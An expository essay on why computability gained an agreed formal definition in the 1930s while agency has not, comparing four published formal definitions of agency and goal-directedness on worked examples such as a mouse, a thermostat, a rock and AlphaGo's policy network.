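# Why agency has no agreed formal definition while computability does, and what that indicates

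## How computability got one definition and agency got several

Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which problems a fixed routine can solve. Its central notion, the computable function, has had an agreed definition since the late 1930s. Several logicians proposed very different definitions, then proved that they pick out the same functions. Agency is, roughly, a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Biologists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers rely on the concept, and some of them have defined it formally, but nobody has proved that their definitions pick out the same systems.

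### Calculating by rote

The logicians of the 1930s wanted to define a familiar notion, the kind of routine schoolchildren follow to multiply long numbers. Logicians call such a routine an effective method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for one. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions. If followed without error, it produces the result after finitely many steps. A person can in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, given as much paper and time as the job takes. The person needs no insight or ingenuity at any point. A function is *effectively calculable* if some effective method yields its value for every input.

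That description is good enough for most purposes, because anyone who claims to have a method can show it and other people can check it. But a proof that no method exists has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet, so it needs a definition of the whole class. In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method to decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, that is, true on logical grounds alone. This is called the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*. The Cambridge mathematician Alan Turing devised the machines that now bear his name to provide the definition that a negative answer required, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains.

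### Four definitions, 1934 to 1936

Addition is a convenient example for comparing the definitions.

Kurt Gödel presented the *general recursive functions* in lectures at Princeton in the spring of 1934, building on a suggestion from the French logician Jacques Herbrand. Here a finite list of equations specifies the function. The list qualifies if, for any inputs, substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals leads to exactly one value. Two equations are enough for addition:

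add(x, 0) = x
add(x, S(y)) = S(add(x, y))

S stands for "the next number after". To find 2 + 1, rewrite add(2, S(0)) as S(add(2, 0)), which is S(2), which is 3.

Alonzo Church, also at Princeton, and his student Stephen Kleene worked with the λ-calculus, a notation for functions in which calculation consists of repeated substitution. Numbers are also functions in this notation. The number 2 is λf.λx.f(f(x)), which applies f twice. Addition is λm.λn.λf.λx.m f (n f x), which applies f n times and then m more times. A function is *λ-definable* if some expression in this notation turns the numeral for each input into the numeral for the right output.

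Church developed the λ-notation as part of a larger system of logic, not to capture calculation. Kleene and a fellow student, J. Barkley Rosser, later showed that the system was inconsistent. Kleene (1981) recalled in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that he thought of an expression for subtracting one while in a dentist's office early in 1932. When he showed it to Church, Church said he had just about convinced himself that there wasn't one. By the fall of 1933 the two had the full concept of λ-definability. Kleene's thesis, published in 1935, called such functions "formally definable", and the term "λ-definable" first appeared in print in 1936.

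*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine with finitely many internal states and a tape divided into squares. At each step, the current state and the symbol on the scanned square determine what the machine writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. Suppose the tape holds two numbers, each written as a block of strokes, with one blank square between them. To add them, the machine moves right to the blank, prints a stroke there, continues to the end of the second block and erases the last stroke. A function is *Turing computable* if some such machine produces its value for every input.

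In New York, Post imagined a worker who moves along an endless row of boxes (*Finite Combinatory Processes*, 1936). The worker follows a fixed list of numbered directions to mark a box, erase the mark, step left or right, or check whether the present box is marked. The routine for addition carries over almost word for word. In a note on the first page, the editor certifies that Post wrote the article independently of Turing's, but Kleene pointed out that Post did know the Princeton work.

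### Who proved what

The first proof that two definitions of computability were equivalent came out of a disagreement between Church and Gödel. Church proposed to Gödel that the effectively calculable functions be defined as the λ-definable ones. Soare's *Computability and Recursion* dates this to around March 1934. Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel offered any definition that seemed even partially satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that λ-definability included it. Gödel introduced the general recursive functions soon after, and Church and Kleene proved that they were the same as the λ-definable functions.

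In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church (1936) stated that a function of positive integers is recursive if and only if it is λ-definable. He gave Kleene most of the credit for the proof, and Kleene published his own account the same year.

Turing learned of the Princeton work when his manuscript was ready to send. He added an appendix, dated 28 August 1936, outlining a proof that his machines and the λ-calculus produce the same sequences. A year later, *Computability and λ-definability* (Turing 1937) gave the detailed version, showing that every λ-definable function is computable by a Turing machine and that every function so computable is general recursive. Every general recursive function had already been proved λ-definable, so the three classes were the same. Post's three-page note offered no proof, but he wrote that he expected his formulation to turn out equivalent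 to recursiveness. It did, as the worker he described is very nearly a Turing machine.

These theorems are about a concept's *extension*, the set of things it applies to. Two definitions can have the same extension but different meanings. Turing's definition mentions machines and Church's does not, so a person could understand one without thinking of the other. *Convergence* means that independently framed definitions have been proved to have the same extension.

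Similar wording, however, doesn't guarantee that two definitions cover the same functions. In 1931 Gödel used the word "recursive" for a narrower class, now called the primitive recursive functions. In their characteristic rule, each value f(x + 1) is calculated from the previous value f(x), using functions already defined. His 1934 definition has nearly the same name and sounds similar, but it covers more functions, including one that Ackermann had described in 1928 and that a person can calculate by rote. These two definitions differ more in what they cover than the lambda calculus and Turing machines, which define the same class of functions despite their very different wording.

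### Why the thesis is not an ordinary theorem

The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that every effectively calculable function is Turing computable. The converse is easy to show, because a person with a pencil can follow a Turing machine's table of instructions without any ingenuity. The thesis itself is harder to prove because it connects a formal class with an informal notion, and a mathematical proof needs exact premises about both.

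The proofs that the formal definitions of computability are equivalent relate those definitions only to one another, so they don't show that any of them captures the informal notion. In 1965 the logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error shared by all the definitions. Turing gave a different kind of support by arguing from what a human calculator can take in and keep track of. An argument like this, which starts from the informal notion and concludes that a formal definition captures it, is a *grounding analysis*. Turing's argument convinced Gödel. By Soare's account, Gödel had still not accepted Church's version of the thesis when it appeared in print, even though one of the two equivalent definitions in it was essentially his own.

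Logicians have since tried to turn the thesis into a theorem. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived a version of it from four axioms about step-by-step computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that such a proof persuades only someone who already accepts the axioms as a satisfactory account of effective calculability, and the claim that they are satisfactory is a second thesis much like the first. Soare prefers to treat Turing's version as a definition that has proved its worth, as the modern definition of a continuous function did. Post objected from the start to calling Church's identification a definition. He called it a "working hypothesis" and worried that the word "definition" would hide the need to keep testing it. Few logicians doubt that the thesis is true, but they disagree about whether it is a theorem, a definition or a hypothesis.

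### A rock, a thermostat and a mouse

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's puzzle of what principle decides whether a rock rolling down a hill, or a thermostat regulating a room, has agency. A mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese can serve as a third case. The rock comes to rest at the bottom of the hill. The thermostat keeps the room near 20 degrees by turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. The mouse reaches the cheese, and if someone blocks its usual passage, it tries another.

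Most people would call the mouse an agent, would not call the rock one, and would hesitate over the thermostat. Yet each fairly reliably ends up in a particular condition. A definition of agency must either explain why that isn't enough or count the rock as an agent. Much of the difficulty concerns *goal-directedness*, the part of agency that involves aiming behavior at an outcome. Goal-directedness involves *ends*, which are goals or norms by which a system's behavior counts as success or failure.

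Two mathematical terms recur in formal work on the question. A *policy* is a rule that gives a system's outputs, or their probabilities, for each history of inputs. The output can depend on earlier inputs as well as the latest one. Many thermostats switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so at 20 degrees it may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. The mouse's policy might give a probability of 0.9 to turning left after a certain sequence of smells and dead ends. Even the rock has a policy of sorts, if its motion counts as output and the pushes it receives count as input.

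A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It describes what would count as doing well, whereas a policy describes what a system does. The mouse might have a utility of 1 for finding cheese and 0 for going hungry. If the left passage leads to cheese with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.3, the expected utilities are 0.8 and 0.3, and a mouse that maximizes expected utility goes left. Doubling every utility, or adding 5 to each, does not change the choice, so the particular numbers carry little meaning.

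### The intentional stance

Dennett's own answer starts from the person predicting what a system will do, who can take one of three stances. From the physical stance, the predictor applies the laws of physics to the system's material make-up. From the design stance, the predictor assumes that the system will work as designed, so an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, the predictor treats the system as rational and as having beliefs and desires. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and expects it to do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

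The stance is very useful for the mouse, because anyone who knows where the cheese is and what the mouse has smelled can predict its route without knowing anything about its neurons. The stance also works for the thermostat ("it wants 20 degrees and believes the room is at 18"), but it adds little to the manual. For the rock, it adds nothing to physics. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behavior the stance predicts reliably and extensively. Abel and colleagues summarize his position as the claim that certain systems are most usefully understood as agents.

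### Description length

If usefulness is the test, one possible measure of it is *description length*, a concept from computability theory. For an object x, this is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen reference machine U, written K_U(x). A million digits alternating between 0 and 1 have a very short description, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. A goal can also shorten a description. For example, "takes the shortest open route to the cheese", together with a map of the maze, may replace a long record of left and right turns.

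The obvious worry is that the answer depends on the machine. It does, but only up to a point, as Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov found independently in the 1960s. Let U and V be two universal machines, that is, machines that can run any other machine's programs once they have a suitable interpreter. The *invariance theorem* states that there is a constant c, the same for every object x, such that

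|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V that runs on U. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x, which is longer than the V-program by the length of the interpreter. The same construction works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

A fixed constant hardly matters for very long objects, but for short ones it can be larger than the description lengths themselves. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the theorem is no use for comparing two objects whose description lengths differ by 50 bits. The theorem also sets no limit on c across all possible machines, so someone who wants a particular object to come out simple can pick a machine with that object built in.

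### Three readings of the missing agreement

Agency may lack an agreed definition because the research is immature. On this view, there is a single notion of agency to find, the existing definitions are early attempts at it, and better ones will eventually converge, as the definitions of computability did in the 1930s.

Another possibility is that agency is a *cluster concept*, meaning that people apply the word when a system has enough features from a list, none of which is always required. The list might include pursuing a goal, adapting to change, planning ahead and staying in working order. There would then be no reason to expect definitions that formalize different features to cover the same systems.

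On the third reading, agency depends on the observer in a way that computability does not. To judge whether a system is an agent, someone must first choose a *frame*, which sets where the system's boundary runs, which variables describe it, which goals are admissible and what counts as adaptation. Abel and colleagues defend a view of this kind. They treat agency as *observer-relative*, meaning that "this is an agent" is true or false only once an observer's frame or interests are specified.

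The readings can be combined. Agency could be a cluster of features, only some of which depend on a frame, and research on the others could still be at an early stage.

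## Four formal definitions of agency applied to the same systems

Two definitions pick out different sets of systems if they disagree about even one system. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers published four formal definitions of agency or goal-directedness, all of which draw on Dennett's intentional stance. We can compare them using four systems: the mouse, the thermostat, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program from 2016. The policy network is a neural network that rates the possible moves in a given board position. Its weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay fixed during play.

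### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, imagine an observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of description. A device description states directly which output follows which history. An agent description names a goal and an environment, and derives the outputs by working out what would serve the goal best. The observer gives each kind a prior probability of one half and applies Bayes' rule. If x stands for the inputs so far and y for the outputs so far, then

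P(agent | x, y) = M_agent(y | x) / (M_agent(y | x) + M_device(y | x)).

M_device(y | x) is the probability of the outputs averaged over all the device descriptions the observer considers, each weighted by its prior. M_agent(y | x) is the same average taken over goals. Each agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation also averages over the possible values of ε.

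In the most general version, a device whose program is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ. The invariance theorem then limits the odds in favor of "agent". A device program can contain a general-purpose planner with a goal written into it, so if the planner takes c bits, those odds can't exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes computing time. But that prior doesn't count the time agent descriptions spend on planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of the goal, though they give no argument for that factor.

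The experiments use a simpler setup, in which a triangle moves around a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons. A device is a table that gives an action for each combination of the last move and the kind of cell ahead, while an agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a negative log-likelihood of 18.16 under the device descriptions and 11.31 under the agent descriptions (lower is better). The gap of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the figures were 18.01 for a device and 37.48 for an agent, overwhelming evidence for a device. Following the walls was also classified as device behavior, although an onlooker might describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls.

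The method can classify a path as an agent's even when the path is inefficient. It did so for one that took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would have been enough. When the triangle set off toward one balloon and then turned toward another, the method at first favored the device description. It favored the agent description once the possible agents included ones that occasionally switch goals. Random movement got a probability of 0.08 of coming from an agent.

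The paper discusses the other cases informally. A falling stone's parabola is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. The thermostat is on a "knife edge", because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo's policy network is a strong candidate for the intentional stance, even when it plays without any search, because a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of weights, while its goal is simply to win at Go.

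The formulas from the grid experiments don't automatically place the thermostat on the borderline between agent and device. Suppose it responds correctly to ten readings of "too cold" and ten of "too warm". A device table has one entry for each reading. With a uniform prior, each entry gives its ten responses a probability of 1/11, so the whole record has a probability of 1/121. If the possible goals are steering toward the set temperature and steering away from it, each gives the record a probability of 1/21, because the average over ε includes agents that always fail. The posterior probability of an agent is then 121/142, or about 0.85. It drops to 0.49 if the observer also considers ten more goals that the thermostat's actions fit only half the time. The probabilities are the same for a mouse that responds correctly to ten smells from the left and ten from the right.

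Suppose the rock has two possible outputs, blocking the pipe and not blocking it, and each has a matching goal. Both kinds of description then assign probability 1/(T + 1) to T steps of blocking, so the posterior stays at one half.

### What the system would do if the world changed

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

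0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The rock in the pipe, by contrast, would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

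*Discovering Agents* turns this into a procedure by dividing the variables of a causal model into two layers. *Object-level variables* record what happens on one occasion: which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it got the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable* that determines how it depends on the others, such as the chance of slipping or the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond.

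The mouse's choice counts as a decision if its decision rule responds to changes in how the mouse gets cheese, but stops responding when the choice has no effects. The second condition rules out systems that react to the world whether or not their reactions have any effect, such as a thermostat that still clicks on in a cold room when its heater is unplugged.

A further test separates goals from means. The mouse adapts to the chance of slipping only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter cuts that link, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so position is a means and cheese is the goal. The procedure provably finds the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions, one of which is that agents always respond optimally to the changes the experimenter makes.

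Kenton and colleagues classify the thermostat by imagining a heater that cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They take the same view of reinforcement learning, in which a system acquires a policy by trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not. For example, AlphaGo's policy network would keep playing for more territory even if someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won.

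The words "in general" matter here. According to the paper, people can be told about a change in plain language. A network with fixed weights that could read about the change and act on it would seem to qualify too, but AlphaGo's network has no input for such information.

Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the definition in *Agents and Devices*. When a system has only a few possible behaviors, such as a single choice between left and right, every policy already has a very short description, so positing a goal can't shorten it. This objection is fair for the version based on program length. They also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock as an agent because it happens to block the pipe perfectly. With the simple formulas from the grid experiments, though, the probability that the rock is an agent stays at one half.

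### Internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume the observer already knows exactly how the system works inside. They ask whether its internal states can consistently be read as beliefs and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs, and they don't compare predictions.

The system is a *Moore machine*. It has internal states, each input moves it to a new state (possibly at random), and its output depends only on its current state. The observer tries to match it with a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden and the decision-maker receives only signals about it. A POMDP specifies the hidden states, the actions, the signals, the probability of each state change and signal, and the reward for each action in each hidden state.

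A consistent reading needs a map ψ from each internal state m to a probability distribution over the hidden states, and it has to meet two conditions:

- If the machine moves from m to m′ on receiving a signal, ψ(m′) must be the distribution that Bayes' rule gives, starting from ψ(m) and taking account of the action and the signal.
- The machine's output in state m must be π\*(ψ(m)), where π\* is the optimal policy for the POMDP.

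On this definition, an agent is a machine together with a POMDP that it solves. The map ψ comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which used it for systems that receive inputs but have no actions or goals.

Biehl and Virgo give an example based on a problem that Sondik solved in 1978, with two hidden states, two actions and two signals. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability of hidden state 1. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose m = 0, meaning certainty that the hidden state is 2. The machine takes action 1, after which the hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The probability of signal 1 is then 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. If signal 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of (1/5) / (1/5 + 3/5)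 = 1/4. The machine's update rule also changes m from 0 to 0.25, so its next output is action 2.

A simple thermostat with two internal states also meets the conditions. The states record whether the last reading was "too cold" or "too warm", and we can interpret them as certainty that the room is too cold or too warm. If the reward is 1 for heating a cold room or not heating a warm one, and 0 otherwise, the thermostat earns the highest possible reward at every step, so its policy is optimal however the temperature changes next.

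The same construction works for AlphaGo's network if the network always plays its highest-rated move. The reward is 1 for playing exactly the moves the network plays. That goal is obviously contrived. It is much harder to say whether those moves are also optimal for winning under some model of the game and the opponent.

The rock qualifies trivially because it has one state and one output, so the single belief it represents never needs updating and its single action is always the best available. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for a doorstop, using a related definition, but notes that such an interpretation isn't necessarily worth taking seriously just because it exists.

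Yet a mouse that makes occasional random mistakes doesn't qualify. Suppose it smells cheese on the left and goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. The internal states that produce these two moves can both follow from the same earlier state and the same smell, so they must represent the same belief. An optimal policy assigns one action to each belief, but this mouse can take either of two actions given the same belief. The observer can keep the interpretation only by treating the randomness as coming from outside the mouse, for example from the ice.

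Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their assumptions are restrictive and that other notions of agent are possible. Their definition requires exact Bayesian updating and perfectly optimal action, but the beliefs need not be true. Whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the machine, so the machine can solve an imaginary problem perfectly while doing badly in its real environment. They also note that their definition, unlike the one in *Discovering Agents*, ignores how the system came to exist.

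### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) again uses prediction. It defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) as how much better than chance we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is optimizing a utility function U.

That requires a model of how a system with utility function U would behave, including one that pursues it badly. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, the authors take the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume nothing further about the system. For a single decision d made after observing s, these policies have the form

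π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]).

The number β measures how strongly the utilities influence the choice. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the policy takes the best option more and more reliably. A negative β favors the worse options. The score of a policy π that chooses among n options is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

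where E_π is the average over the situations and decisions that π produces. With several decisions, the scores for each are added together, and π_β takes later consequences into account.

In the authors' example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is before moving. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8 fits β = log 2 best, since 2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average log-probability of its moves is then

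0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, although a minus sign would fix this, according to the paper.

A thermostat that always switches correctly has exactly the same structure, so it also scores 0.69. The room is too cold or too warm with equal probability, the heater is on or off, and the temperature moves toward the setting or away from it.

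MacDermott and colleagues prove that this measure has several desirable properties. Rescaling or shifting the utilities leaves the score unchanged. A system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, so a thermostat with its heater unplugged scores 0 for room temperature. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options. AlphaGo's first move on an empty board has 361 options, so it could contribute at most log 361, or about 5.9, to the score. Against a fixed opponent, the policy network's score for winning is above 0, because it wins far more often than random play would.

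The rock's score depends on the model. If blocking the pipe is the only possible output, the rock scores log 1 = 0. If the model allows for rocks that don't fit, the actual rock always produces the better of two possible outputs and scores 0.69, the same as the mouse.

An observer who doesn't know the system's goal can try many utility functions and take the highest score. Both versions were tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where the system must get from one top corner to the other without falling off the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it upward. Making the policy take random actions more often lowered both scores toward 0. Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four made the task easier and lowered the score for the task's actual reward, because more policies do well on an easy task and success is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score with an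 unknown goal stayed high because the best policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, which looks like strong pursuit of a narrower goal.

### The dispute over mechanism variables

MacDermott and Tom Everitt, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worked on both *Discovering Agents* and the later *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mainly criticizes the earlier paper for never defining what makes a variable a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues draw their cheese example twice, once as an ordinary causal model and once with mechanism variables added. They regard these as essentially the same model, but the earlier paper's algorithm finds an agent only in the version with mechanism variables. MEG gives both versions the same score.

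*Discovering Agents* partly helps to distinguish mechanisms from object-level variables when a situation repeats. A change to a mechanism lasts through every trial, so the mouse can learn about it, while a change to an object-level variable affects a single trial after the learning is over. Experimenters can use this difference in a laboratory. It is less useful when a situation occurs only once, and someone can still draw the model without mechanisms and conclude that there is no agent.

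The later paper also criticizes the earlier method for treating utilities as variables in the world, when Dennett's approach makes them part of the observer's hypothesis. It criticizes the method's yes-or-no verdict too, because Dennett considers agency a matter of degree.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" acknowledges an advantage of the earlier method. MEG measures behavior only in the situations the system actually encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. The earlier method tests how behavior changes under interventions, which might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behavior.

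### The verdicts compared

In the table, "authors" marks a verdict that the authors give themselves, and "derived" marks one that follows from applying their definition.

| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Biehl and Virgo | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that always goes toward the cheese | Same as the thermostat, given the same record (derived) | Agent, if it would adapt (authors) | Agent, read as seeking cheese (derived) | 0.69 (authors) |
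| Mouse that does so with probability 0.8 | Depends on the goals considered (derived) | Agent only if it would adapt (derived) | No consistent reading (derived) | 0.19 (authors) |
| Thermostat | Borderline (authors) | Not an agent; an agent together with its design process (authors) | Agent, read as regulating temperature (derived) | 0.69 (derived) |
| Rock that fits the pipe | Probability stays at one half (derived) | Not an agent (authors) | Agent, but only trivially (derived) | 0 or 0.69, depending on the model (derived) |
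| AlphaGo's policy network | Strongly invites the intentional stance (authors) | Not an agent (derived from the authors' general view of frozen policies) | Agent for a contrived goal, if it always plays its top-rated move (derived) | Above 0 for winning (derived) |

Some of these differences could reflect different kinds of answer. *Agents and Devices* yields a probability and MEG a score, while the other two definitions give a yes or no. Perhaps a suitable cutoff would make them agree.

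Suppose a clockwork mouse always turns toward the smell of cheese, exactly as a living mouse does. If an experimenter reversed the effect of every movement, the living mouse would eventually learn to turn the other way, but the clockwork one would not. Before the reversal, the two mice behave identically, so both score 0.69 on MEG, and the formula in *Agents and Devices* gives both the same probability of being an agent. *Discovering Agents* counts only the living mouse as an agent. No cutoff can separate two systems with the same score, so changing the cutoff would not make either measure of actual behavior pick out the same agents as a definition based on what a system would do if things were different.

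The definitions may seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean that the observer looked at the wrong variables. The clockwork mouse could provide plenty of evidence of goal-directedness and still fail a test of adaptation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that no such measure is objective and that each indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

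But the authors often treat their definitions as competing. Kenton and colleagues describe calling the rock an agent as an error, which makes sense only if both definitions are meant to capture the same concept. MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as an improvement on *Discovering Agents* and a closer match to Dennett's idea. They also suggest narrowing the gap by calculating MEG for behavior under interventions. That could distinguish the living mouse from the clockwork one while keeping a graded score, but they leave it for future work.

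The definitions of computability all classified functions of whole numbers, but the definitions of agency start from different kinds of objects. One starts from a record of inputs and outputs, another from the results of experiments on a causal model, another from a full account of a machine's internal states, and MEG from a policy and a model of its effects. Proving any two of them equivalent would first require specifying how to translate between these objects. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* (2026) still described a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as pending.

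## Finite mechanical steps and Turing's analysis of a human calculator

Turing started from an activity, human calculation, rather than from the intentional stance that the four definitions of agency drew on. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and Turing asked which processes such a person could carry out. His answer takes up only a few pages, and *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints the central passages.

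### From squared paper to a machine

Suppose a clerk is adding 478 and 256 in columns, on squared paper like a child's arithmetic book. Turing first replaces the page with a strip one square high. The clerk can write the columns one after another, leaving every third square for the answer:

4 2 _ 7 5 _ 8 6 _

The clerk has a finite stock of symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that nobody could tell them apart. This limit matters little, because the clerk can use several symbols in place of one, as with the two digits of 17. But people can't take in a long string at a glance. To tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999, we have to count the digits.

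For the same reason, the clerk can observe only a limited number of squares at one moment. Turing calls this limit B. Here B is 3, since the clerk looks at one column at a time.

The clerk also has finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing argues that if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. Column addition needs only two, one for carrying a 1 and one for carrying nothing. If a calculation seems to need more complicated states of mind, the clerk can write more down instead.

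The work breaks down into simple operations, each of which changes at most one symbol, and only in a square the clerk is observing. The clerk can also look at other squares, but only those within a fixed distance L of the squares already in view (here, 3 squares). Turing illustrates this limit with a very long mathematical paper. Finding Theorem 157767733443477 takes many operations, because the reader has to compare numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the digits in pencil.

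Finally, the observed symbols and the state of mind together determine what the clerk does next and what state of mind follows.

Given these limits, a finite table can describe everything the clerk does. With n states of mind, k symbols and B squares, there are at most n × k^B situations. For two states, eleven symbols (the digits and the blank) and three squares, the limit is 2 × 11³ = 2,662. Only 200 of these come up while there are digits left to add. In one of them, the clerk sees 8, 6 and a blank with nothing carried, writes 4, and moves to the next column carrying 1. The other columns give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 and 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 734.

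A machine can follow the same table if it has an internal state for each state of mind. This machine observes three squares at once. A standard Turing machine scans only one, but it can do the same work with extra states. It reads the 8 and moves right in a state that stands for "8 so far", then reads the 6 and moves right in a state that stands for "14 so far". Then it prints 4 and moves five squares left through states that preserve the carry. Because B and L are fixed, a finite number of extra states is enough.

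Turing defends treating a state of mind as no more than a machine's internal state by imagining a clerk who stops after every step, goes away and forgets all about the work. The clerk must leave a note explaining how to carry out one step and write the next note. This note, which consists of symbols on paper, replaces the state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the richness of a state of mind makes no difference. The calculation depends only on what the clerk does on seeing each possible group of symbols, which a finite table can list.

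### Doubts about the analysis

Several logicians have worried about Turing's step from a page to a tape. Robin Gandy, Turing's doctoral student, thought Turing argued for it "much too briefly". Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church’s Thesis Again*, points out that people insert extra sheets and throw old ones away as they calculate, so their workspace changes shape while Turing's tape does not. Nobody has found a function that a person could calculate by rote with this extra freedom but a Turing machine could not.

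Gödel raised a deeper objection in 1972, writing that Turing had disregarded the mind's constant development, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This may well be true of mathematicians, but it is less convincing about clerks, because someone who needs new insights to continue is no longer following an effective method.

Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts Church's thesis but argues that conceptual analyses based on Turing's work are circular. Turing machines manipulate marks, so we have to specify which marks stand for which numbers. A notation could write n as n strokes followed by Y or N, depending on whether the nth Turing machine ever halts. No Turing machine can determine this from ordinary numerals, but in the new notation it only has to read the last letter. To exclude such notations, we have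 to require that the link between marks and numbers is computable, and computability is what we were trying to analyze. If Rescorla is right, Turing identified the correct class of functions without fully explaining the concept of computability.

### Sieg's and Gandy's restatements

The philosopher Wilfried Sieg condensed Turing's limits into conditions of three kinds, which Shagrir, in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*, sets out as follows:

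- *Determinacy*: what the calculator can immediately recognize settles the next step uniquely.
- *Boundedness*: there is a fixed bound on how many configurations of symbols the calculator can immediately recognize, and another on how many states matter.
- *Locality*: the calculator changes only what is in immediate view, and looks next at something within a bounded distance of it.

This version starts from the premise that a person calculating by rote must satisfy the conditions. It then proves, as a separate theorem, that anything satisfying them, whether or not it is a person, computes only Turing-computable functions. As with Dershowitz and Gurevich's axioms, anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt the premise.

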